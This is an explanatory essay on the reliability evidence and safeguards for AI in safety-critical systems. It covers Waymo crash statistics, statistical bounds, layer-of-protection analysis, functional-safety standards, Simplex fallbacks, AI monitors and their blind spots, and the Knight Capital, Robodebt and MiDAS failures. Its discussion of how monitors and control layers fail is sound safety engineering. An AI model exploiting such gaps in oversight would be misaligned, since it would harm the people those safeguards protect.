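The best check on Waymo's figures comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash narratives and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

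Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. One possible reason for the smaller reductions is that robotaxis carry expensive sensors, so the repair cost of a minor bump more easily passes the damage threshold for a police report.

The study's judgements are independent, but its crash reports and mileage figures both come from Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also say that reading narratives by hand is unsustainable as the fleets grow.

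Another objection is that many of the cars are empty and so have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not a car is occupied. The reduction in airbag deployments is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty cars can't explain much of the result.

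The average driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, because the average includes drunk and exhausted people in old cars. Waymo cites insurance data for 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This comparison excludes old cars but still includes drunk drivers.

The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets. The result has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, over only 7.1 million miles, found an 80% reduction.

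### Deaths, freeways and snow

Although 271.3 million miles is close to 275 million, Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. It doesn't report deaths separately from the rest of its "serious injury or worse" category, which contains three crashes. If none of the three was fatal, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If all three were fatal, the observed rate would be about the same. Both figures are close to the national human average for 2013, which is a poor benchmark because it includes freeways, rural roads and motorcycles.

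A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate could easily fail Kalra and Paddock's test. It would average 0.6 deaths per 275 million miles, so it would have only a 55% chance of driving that far without a death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Cars with 95% fewer serious crashes are unlikely to have more fatal ones. But that inference assumes the usual relationship between serious and fatal crashes, and an automated driver might make fatal errors that human drivers don't. Waymo has reconstructed past fatal crashes in simulation and reports that its system avoided most of them. This is encouraging, but the simulations cover only the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers already cause.

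The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the five areas get no appreciable snow, so there is little or no mileage to support claims about driving in either condition. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. This doesn't weaken the result for those roads, but it limits the operating domain to which the result applies.

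### How a clean record misleads

**Tests that don't match use.** The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the system will meet in use. Suppose the plant's engineers test the model on 3,000 days of records from a river that never carries ash, and find no errors. If ash reaches the plant's river one day in 200 and the model always underdoses it, the true failure rate is at least 1 in 200, five times the rule's bound of 1 in 1,000. More error-free days from the first river would lower the bound but leave the true failure rate unchanged.

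A fair sample can also go out of date when the environment changes, such as when a forest burns upstream or a robotaxi company expands to a city with icy winters. Littlewood and Strigini observed that engineers couldn't convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another, because they had no general measure of how demanding a setting is. Engineers have the same problem with neural networks.

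**Model updates.** A new version of the software may behave differently even if the world stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version. On this strict view, every update resets n to zero. If the plant retrains its model each year, no version can have more than 365 clean days, so the best bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 120 per day.

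Littlewood and Strigini warn that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. Retraining is especially hard to judge because it can change a network's response to any input, including those the old version handled well. Resetting the count after an update is not always the cautious choice. If the old version failed and its developers fixed the fault, a reset also discards the evidence that they released a faulty version.

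Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, arguing that splitting them would leave too little data for each. This is less true than it was, because the fleet drove roughly 50 million miles between March and June 2026, and at that rate a release in use for six weeks might cover 23 million. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 87 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 15, which is enough for a useful comparison. The same distance is too short for a useful comparison of serious injuries, because even a release with none could support a claim of only about 40% fewer than human drivers.

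**Correlated trials.** The plant's model sets about 30,000 doses in three weeks. Three clean weeks are weak evidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 doses, because consecutive doses, like the twelve images of a no-entry sign, are not independent. Suppose errors come in runs of 60, each lasting an hour. A model that gets 1 dose in 10,000 wrong would then have a 95% chance of three clean weeks, compared with 5% if its errors were independent.

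*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for correlation between tests by treating the chance that one failure follows another as a second unknown. A simpler remedy is to count storms or weeks instead of doses, which gives a smaller n that better reflects the amount of independent evidence.

**Unrecorded failures.** Anthropic's web test produced a false homicide tip, but nobody at the company knew until someone read the transcript. If people notice only a fraction of failures, the bound on the failure rate must be divided by that fraction. Suppose an insurer issues 30,000 denials and no patient wins an appeal. If patients appeal only 5% of wrong denials, and always win, the record supports an upper bound of 1 wrong denial in 500, rather than the 1 in 10,000 it would support if they appealed every wrong denial. Crash statistics also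 omit dangerous driving that hurts no one, such as passing a stopped school bus, which led Waymo to recall its software.

A record can also be too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car's planned move. A false alarm and a missed danger are both failures with very different consequences, but they look the same in a log that records only "failure". Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a detailed log leaves some cases unclear, such as when the monitor brakes and nothing happens. Somebody then has to work out what would have happened without the braking.

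### Adding what the engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the trial results. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as design reviews or experience with similar systems. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the trial results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when trials produce few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on these unjustified details.

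Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only the prior beliefs they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000." Many prior distributions fit that statement. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion, so the result holds for all the others.

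Suppose the engineers begin with that 90% confidence and want to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 per demand. In the least favourable case, the good systems have a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 and the bad ones have a rate barely above 1 in 10,000. Bad systems this close to the limit are the hardest to expose by testing.

If 1,000 such systems, 900 good and 100 bad, each face 8,300 demands, about 828 of the good systems and 44 of the bad ones will get through without a failure. Of these 872 systems, 828 are good, which is 95%. The engineers therefore need about 8,300 demands without a failure instead of 30,000.

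The saving depends almost entirely on the initial confidence:

| Initial confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean demands needed |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

In the first row, the engineers need slightly more testing than under the rule of three, while in the last row they have assumed what they set out to show. The method is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for the initial figure, and a manufacturer has an incentive to choose a high one.

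A development process's track record is one possible reason to expect its next system to meet a reliability target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a process has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%. But the eight earlier systems would have to be truly similar, and showing by testing alone that each met a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 demands would take 300,000 failure-free demands per system. In practice, much of the 90% is likely to rest on expert judgement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) regard that as unavoidable in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, so they want to treat the expert's confidence formally.

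The same approach lets assessors keep part of an old record when operating conditions change, where they often keep all of it or none. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven through the winter without a failure and continues into summer. The assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. With this assumption, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as much as about 120 summer ones without a failure. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is as safe.

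That example keeps the software the same and leaves updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier studies that apply similar reasoning to updated vehicles and assume that the update is an improvement. For a retrained network, that assumption needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of the old and new versions on the same difficult cases.

They also describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer begins with a small deployment and expands it as the clean record grows. At the water plant, the engineers might at first let the AI system change an operator's dose by no more than a tenth, and could widen that range after each clean season. Each time they retrained the model, they would still have to decide how much of the earlier record counted as evidence.

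## Which automatic safeguards can replace a human decision?

The water plant's engineers may never show that the dosing model is reliable enough on its own, but they can put other equipment between the model and the town so that a wrong dose does less harm. Much of that equipment has to act without an operator, because nobody can judge 1,440 doses a day.

### Multiplying the layers

Engineers in the chemical industry use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate how much such equipment helps. They pick one cause and one harmful outcome and estimate how often the cause occurs. They list each safeguard that could prevent the outcome on its own, multiply the cause's frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, and compare the result with a target.

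Suppose that twice a year the AI system sends the pump an unsafe setpoint, a dose high enough to make the water harmful. A hard limit in the pump's controller blocks any dose above 5 milligrams per litre. The limit fails one time in 100, perhaps because a technician raised it for a test and forgot to lower it. The second safeguard is a chlorine trip, which automatically closes the outlet valve when the water leaving the tank contains too much chlorine. The trip also fails one time in 100.

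2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002 overdoses a year

That is 2 overdoses in 10,000 years if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that the trip and the AI system share one chlorine sensor, and that a fault in this sensor causes one in ten unsafe setpoints. When the sensor reads too low, the AI system raises the dose. The trip gets the same low reading and leaves the valve open, so its probability of failure for these setpoints is 1.

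Other causes: 1.8 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00018

Faulty sensor: 0.2 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.002

Total: 0.00218 overdoses a year

The expected number of overdoses at the plant is now about 22 in 10,000 years, eleven times as many as before. Replacing the trip with one that fails only one time in 1,000 would reduce that number by 7%, while giving the trip a separate sensor would reduce it by 91%.

Chambers includes a similar calculation for the driverless factory vehicle. A navigation error that leads to a collision occurs once in ten years, and four layers reduce this to one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target. But two of the layers, a remote override and an emergency stop button, need an operator to act. Without them, the rate is one collision in 10,000 years, ten times worse than the target. A third layer is software that detects anomalies in the vehicle's behaviour. Chambers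 warns that it could fail together with the main AI system if both learned from similar data. If this layer is also excluded, only a second collision-avoidance system is left, and the rate is one collision in 1,000 years.

### Why the AI system gets no credit

Engineers can justify a figure like 1 in 100 for a limit or a trip because they have long experience of building and testing such equipment. The general standard for this work is IEC 61508, which covers electrical and programmable systems that carry out safety functions. It defines four safety integrity levels:

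| Level | Probability of failure on demand, if the function rarely has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts often or continuously |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

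Each level also has requirements for how people design, review and test the system.

Safety engineers usually give an AI component no credit, meaning they assume it never prevents the accident. At the plant, one reason is that the model's errors are already in the calculation as the two unsafe setpoints a year, so the model can't also count as protection against them.

Another obstacle to building a model as a separate safeguard is that IEC 61508 expects developers to trace software back to written safety requirements. This is difficult for a neural network, according to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). In the report's example, where the goal is to detect every pedestrian on the road, someone would have to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person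 in a wheelchair.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, adds that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, which falls short of the hourly rates in the table. The comparison is loose because accuracy is measured per input, while the table gives failures per hour. A model that checks for obstacles once a second with 99% accuracy is wrong 36 times an hour, but many of those errors would do no harm if the next image corrected them. Even so, the gap is wide enough that engineers would need strong evidence that the errors don't persist.

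Giving a safeguard no credit may be too strict at level 1. By the rule of three, 30 demands without a failure support a failure probability of at most 1 in 10. A test rig could produce those demands in an afternoon, but they would have to represent the conditions the safeguard will face.

The model's quality still matters when it gets no credit, because it determines how often the other layers have to act. Eighteen months without an unsafe setpoint would support the upper bound of two a year used in the calculation. A big advantage of separate layers is that the engineers can realistically collect the evidence they need about the model, because the limit and the trip provide the remaining factor of 10,000.

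### What the standards now allow

TR 5469 classifies AI by its role in a safety-related system. The examples here are from the water plant.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in the safety-related system | A neural network that decides when to close the valve |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system without making its decisions | A model that checks the trip's sensor for faults |
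| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | A tool for testing the trip's software |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The dosing model |
| D | Is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function | A model that schedules repairs to the office heating |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into class II or III. At level D, any class is acceptable and the model may keep learning while in use. At the other levels, the model has to stop learning before it enters service, and there is no accepted way to use class III technology.

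The dosing model belongs at level C because the report's example of an indirect effect is a technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the model is in class III, that creates a problem for the plant that a separate trip doesn't automatically solve. One way to deal with it is to design the layers for a much worse model than the engineers expect. Even if the model produced an unsafe setpoint every day, the limit and the trip would hold overdoses to one in 27 years. A third independent layer that fails one time in 100 would reduce that to one in about 2,700 years.

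The boundary between levels C and D is open to dispute. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system for ships that refuel with hydrogen. The system forecasts how leaking gas will spread, so that operators can act before the gas is concentrated enough to burn. If it reaches that concentration, a conventional emergency shutdown acts regardless of the forecast. The paper places the AI system at level D. But the system is meant to reduce how often the costly shutdown is needed, which looks more like level C.

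In this design, the forecast and the shutdown can also use the same sensor readings. A fault in the AI system can't disable the shutdown, which is the last layer of protection, because the two are separate. But if a hydrogen sensor reads too low, both the early warning and the shutdown could fail, so an analyst shouldn't count them as two independent layers.

TR 5469 offers only guidance. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements, but Flehmig and colleagues still described it as a committee draft in October 2026. DIN's German project page for part 1 of TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence*, lists AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI as a development tool. The comment period on part 3, a set of examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project page, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

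IEC 61508 is also under revision. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition doesn't recommend AI above level 1. The entry seems narrower than AI in general, since TR 5469 gives its title as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". A draft of part 1 of the new edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, would cover class I software, and class II if developers also meet the requirements of TS 22440, but it offers no such route for class III. The software part of the new edition reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, according to IEC's project page.

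### Limits and delays

The simplest safeguard for the plant is a fixed limit. The AI system proposes a dose, and a few lines of ordinary code compare it with a minimum and a maximum. If the dose is outside the range, the code sends the pump the nearest permitted value and raises an alarm.

Fixed limits work well against absurd values but poorly against plausible but wrong ones. When peat reached the plant, for example, the AI system kept to its usual dose of 2 milligrams per litre, which was too low. A minimum of 3 would have protected the town, but on ordinary days it would leave 2 milligrams per litre in the water, twice the target. TR 5469 notes more generally that tight limits make the system behave like the limiter and remove the benefit of using AI.

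The engineers could let the permitted range vary with the state of the river. A conventional formula might raise the minimum dose whenever the water is cloudy. But peat makes water brown without making it cloudy, so this limit would not have helped either.

**Rate limits** restrict how fast an output can change. If the dose can change by only 0.05 milligrams per litre each minute, an AI system needs 40 minutes to cut it from 2 to zero. But rate limits do not stop a slow drift towards a wrong dose, and if a storm changes the river within minutes, a correct increase would arrive too late. The engineers could allow fast increases and only slow decreases, since the fixed maximum already guards against overdoses. A related safeguard limits the total change, such as the number of licences that an office's AI system can invalidate in one night.

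**A delay before effect** gives other equipment time to act. The plant's contact tank already provides one. After a wildfire, a sensor halfway along the tank would give 15 minutes' warning, which is too little for an operator but enough for an automatic valve that closes in five minutes.

A delay is useless unless a person or an automated check reviews the output in the meantime. Neither reviewed the quota cut by Google's rightsizer during its delay. Delays also hold back correct outputs, which matters most in an emergency.

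### A simple controller that takes over

Limits can block a bad command without providing a good one to replace it. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple, well-tested one that takes over before the process becomes dangerous.

The designers first work out the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the process safe. In every cycle, a switch predicts the state that the complex controller's next command would produce. If that state is in the set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over while recovery is still possible.

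For example, suppose an AI system drives a factory vehicle at 2 metres per second, and the simple controller can only brake, at 1 metre per second squared. The vehicle needs 2 metres to stop. If the switch and the brakes together take 0.4 seconds to respond, the vehicle travels another 0.8 metres before it starts to slow. The simple controller must take over while the obstacle is still at least 2.8 metres away. If the switch is set to 2 metres, the vehicle will hit the obstacle even if the brakes work perfectly.

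TR 5469 includes the same pattern without calling it Simplex, and warns that inertia can carry a process into danger after the switch. This problem is extreme at the water plant. If the switch relies on the outlet sensor, the tank already holds 500 cubic metres of badly dosed water when the simple controller takes over. Changing the dose at the pump doesn't correct that water, so the outlet valve has to close and the operators have to treat the water again or drain it.

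The simple controller might dose a constant 3 milligrams per litre. That is enough for peat, but perhaps not for ash, so it is a trusted controller only for the conditions the engineers analysed. It also runs rarely, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for months unless engineers test it regularly.

### A checker beside the model

The Simplex switch needs a reliable way to recognise danger. When a formula can't provide one, engineers may add a monitor that looks for signs that the model is making a mistake.

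An input monitor compares the current readings with the training data and activates a fallback if they are too unlike anything in the data. An output monitor compares the model's answer with a known boundary or with another model's answer. TR 5469 also discusses using the model's own confidence, but warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence.

Neither kind of monitor can detect what its sensors don't measure. An input monitor would have found nothing unusual on the morning of the peat incident, but a sensor that measures how much ultraviolet light the water absorbs could have detected the dissolved organic matter. Such a sensor is cheap, and in this case it would be a better purchase than a more sophisticated monitor.

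*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor called FAME for AI in cars. The paper argues that developers can build a safety case under the vehicle standard ISO 26262 even if the AI component fails silently, because the monitor detects the failure and triggers a safe state. This argument is sound if the monitor detects nearly all dangerous failures, but somebody has to show that it does. A monitor that catches 90% of the plant's unsafe setpoints would still miss one every five years.

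If the monitor is itself a neural network, it may make errors on the same inputs as the model it checks. TR 5469 suggests having different teams build the two systems with different training data, labelling rules and sensors. This should help, except in situations missing from both sets of training data, which might include wildfires.

### Too many trips, or no safe state

A monitor that reacts to every small anomaly rarely misses a real problem, but it raises many false alarms. The plant's AI system sets 525,600 doses a year, and two of them are unsafe. If a monitor wrongly rejects one safe dose in 1,000, it will close the valve needlessly about 526 times a year, or about ten times a week. Only about one closure in 264 would respond to an unsafe dose. If one needless closure in 100 left the town without water, the monitor would cause about five water outages a year.

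Operators would probably switch it off long before that. A safeguard that trips too often can therefore end up providing no protection, even though its calculated probability of failure on demand is still very low.

Safety engineers often reduce false trips by installing three sensors and requiring two of them to agree. One faulty sensor then can't close the valve or keep it open by itself. If each sensor misses a dangerous dose one time in 100, independently of the others, two or more miss it only about 3 times in 10,000. Voting doesn't help if all three sensors sit in the same fouled pipe, because the fouling can make them fail together.

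Other processes can't simply stop. Switching off a ventilator can kill the patient, and a driverless car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. These systems need a fallback that keeps working, even if less well.

The fallback may not have to work for long, which makes it easier to build. Suppose a car's simple backup system can drive to the hard shoulder in one minute and fails on average once in 1,000 hours of driving. That failure rate would be unacceptable for a whole journey, but the probability of a failure in that one minute is only about 1 in 60,000. An aircraft over an ocean may need its fallback for hours, so the same rate would be far too high.

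### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in August 2012 because its trading software, which did not use AI, had no effective limit or automatic stop. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. That server still had Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop, and hadn't retested Power Peg afterward. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg.

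When trading opened on August 1, orders with this flag activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market without counting completed trades. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, and its eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight had several safeguards, but none could stop this failure:

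- A fixed limit restricted the price of an order, not the number of orders. It didn't apply to these 212 orders anyway, because they had arrived before the market opened.
- The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. If the positions grew at a steady rate, the account passed the limit in less than a second.
- No checker compared the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it.
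- Staff watched a screen that showed positions but not the limits. It sounded no alarms, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

The system had also sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before trading began, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

The attempted fallback made things worse because technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and these began to run Power Peg as well. An earlier version of the software is a safe state only if somebody has checked that it is safe under current conditions. Knight could have reached a safe state by disconnecting from the market, but its staff had no clear guidance on when to do so.

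People were involved throughout the 45 minutes and could have stopped the orders, but they lacked the information to understand the problem quickly, and every minute they spent looking for it was expensive. A simple program that disconnected the server at the $2 million limit could have stopped the orders before anyone had diagnosed the problem. It might occasionally have stopped legitimate trading, but that would have cost little by comparison.

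Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule on brokers' market access, according to an SEC press release (2013). IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch* quotes an SEC official, Daniel Hawke, who said brokers should consider each component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions". An FMEA starts with the same question. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when leftover test data caused a loss of nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

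### The advice from nine agencies

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA, published voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises operators to limit AI's active control of infrastructure "without a human in the loop". It also states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

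Much of the agencies' other advice matches the designs above. They advise operators to set thresholds for returning the process to conventional automation or manual control, plan how to bypass a failed AI system, and compare a monitor's false alarms with the number of real problems. They also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand, which would weaken manual control as a fallback.

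The advice to keep a human in the loop is harder to apply. The water plant can't let an AI system set the dose every minute if a person must approve every command. If the advice only requires a person to supervise the system, Knight followed it and still lost $460 million.

The agencies give two reasons, safety and "latency limitations". Latency is the delay before a system responds, and the agencies say elsewhere that AI may be too slow for some control tasks. Waiting for a person would add to that delay, so latency is a reason to keep AI out of fast control rather than to add a human to it. The agencies also warn that problems with AI in active control "can escalate before operators become aware of them", which is a good reason to be cautious about AI control and equally about relying on the operator.

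Human intervention can add risk. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too cautiously, without realising there is black ice on the road.

Where AI changes the control logic itself, CISA and the other agencies suggest protections other than human approval: safety thresholds, alternative sensors or additional points where a person can intervene. The advice is most useful if operators apply it to decisions slow enough for a person to judge and leave faster ones to conventional equipment.

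Each morning, the AI system at the water plant could propose a table of doses for each level of flow and cloudiness. An operator would compare it with the previous day's table and approve or reject it. A conventional controller would then use the approved table to set the dose every minute, so one decision a day would replace 1,440. An operator who had seen smoke on the way to work would have time to reject the usual table. If the smoke arrived after the operator had approved the table, the town would still depend on the outlet valve and its separate sensor.

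## What changes when the process is an institution?

The water plant's last defence is a valve that closes when a sensor measures too little chlorine. A benefits office has no equivalent, because no instrument measures whether a person owes a debt or has committed fraud. In the 2010s, government systems in Australia and Michigan made such decisions automatically and got very many of them wrong. The Australian system averaged people's incomes, and the Michigan one matched records using fixed rules. Neither used modern machine learning, but they are still useful cases for AI because much of the damage came from what happened around the calculation, which would have been the same with a trained model.

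### How an average became a debt

Robodebt was a scheme that ran in Australia from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Many of these benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. The government compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated how much benefit the person should have received.

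Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A student works for the first half of the tax year, earning A$1,600 a fortnight and claiming nothing. She studies for the other half, earns nothing and correctly receives A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights.

Average income: 13 × 1,600 ÷ 26 = A$800 a fortnight

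Benefit at that income: 500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = A$150

Debt: 13 × (500 − 150) = A$4,550

She owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the public inquiry into the scheme, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. Students are especially unlikely to have stable earnings, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide.

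The law required the government to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how recipients instead had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements that were several years old. The department had the power to demand those documents itself. A lawyer in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains that nobody can be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a given fortnight by looking at an annual figure.

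Officials received repeated warnings. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal to cabinet said the scheme needed no new law. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average didn't prove a debt. The department kept using the method and didn't appeal, although an appeal could have led to a public ruling. A law firm told the department in 2018 that averaging was unlawful, and the department left the opinion in draft. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not".

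More than 400,000 people received debts based on averaging. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all these debts to zero, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024).

### Michigan's error rates

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, in late 2013. It was meant to run "without human intervention", according to a state document described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Among other things, it approved and paid benefits, then reversed the approvals and charged the recipients with fraud. They had to repay the money with penalties of up to four times the original amount.

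MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Associated Press (2017) specifies that the 93% applies to findings made by the computer. In 2017 the agency finished a wider review, which found error rates of 85% for about 40,000 computer-only findings and 44% for about 22,600 findings in which staff had some part.

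Staff may not have halved the error rate themselves, because they may have handled different kinds of cases, and "some part" could mean very little involvement. Even if they caused the whole difference, this safeguard still left 44% of accusations wrong, far above the one-in-ten failure rate that process-safety analysts allow a trained operator.

Another common figure, 92%, is the share of appealed findings that judges did not uphold. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) calls this MiDAS's error rate. Appealed cases may not be typical, as with Cigna's refusals, but reviews of cases outside the courts show that the appealed MiDAS cases were not unusual.

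Part of the failure came from a fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often issued findings without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. But even with perfect data, most of a detector's accusations can be false if fraud is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claimants commit fraud, and an AI model flags 90% of them and 10% of the honest claimants. It flags 18 people who committed fraud and 98 who didn't, so 84% of its accusations are wrong, even though its developers could truthfully describe it as 90% accurate.

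### An STPA of Robodebt

STPA doesn't require the controlled process to be physical. For Robodebt, the losses would include people paying money they don't owe and people suffering distress or going without essentials. The list should also include the public failing to recover money it overpaid, since otherwise the safest scheme would be one that never collects anything.

The matching hazards are a recorded debt that the person doesn't owe, collection from someone who has had no real chance to object, and an overpayment that nobody pursues.

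In the control structure, ministers set the policy and the savings they expect. The department turns the policy into a rule for calculating debts. The automated system applies the rule and issues two commands, one to raise a debt and one to start collecting it. Feedback comes from tax records, recipients' replies, complaints and tribunal rulings.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
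| Not given | The system raises no debt, although payslips show an overpayment | An overpayment nobody pursues |
| Given when unsafe | It raises a debt from an average, although the person's earnings varied | A debt the person doesn't owe |
| Given at the wrong time | It starts collection before the person has seen the notice | Collection without a chance to object |
| Kept up too long | It keeps collecting after a tribunal has found no debt | A debt the person doesn't owe |

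One loss scenario for the second row starts with a woman who finds a job, stops claiming benefits and moves house. Two years later, the department writes to her old address to ask about her income. The system's process model, its estimate of her earnings, is the annual average, and only her reply could correct it. She never sees the letter, so the system treats the lack of a reply as agreement and calculates a debt from the average. The plant's AI system made much the same error when the chlorine sensor was on hold.

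A simple fix would have been to add a second source of feedback. When someone didn't reply, the department could have used its power to get payslips from the employer. That would have taken staff time, and the scheme was attractive partly because it saved staff time.

A more important feedback path was missing higher up. A tribunal ruling cancelled one person's debt but left the averaging rule in place for everyone else. Some officials knew about the rulings, so telling officials about them would not have been enough. The control structure also needed someone with the duty and authority to suspend the rule after, for example, a third ruling against it.

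### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

A wrong debt notice has the same letterhead and cites the same law as a correct one, and every clerk who handles it can follow the procedure correctly. Any laboratory can confirm a hazard such as chlorine below 0.5 milligrams per litre, but people can read the same benefits file and disagree about whether the decision was right. Fraud is particularly hard to establish because it requires intent, which a mismatch between two records doesn't show. Even the 93% error rate for fraud findings in Michigan is based on officials' judgements about earlier official judgements.

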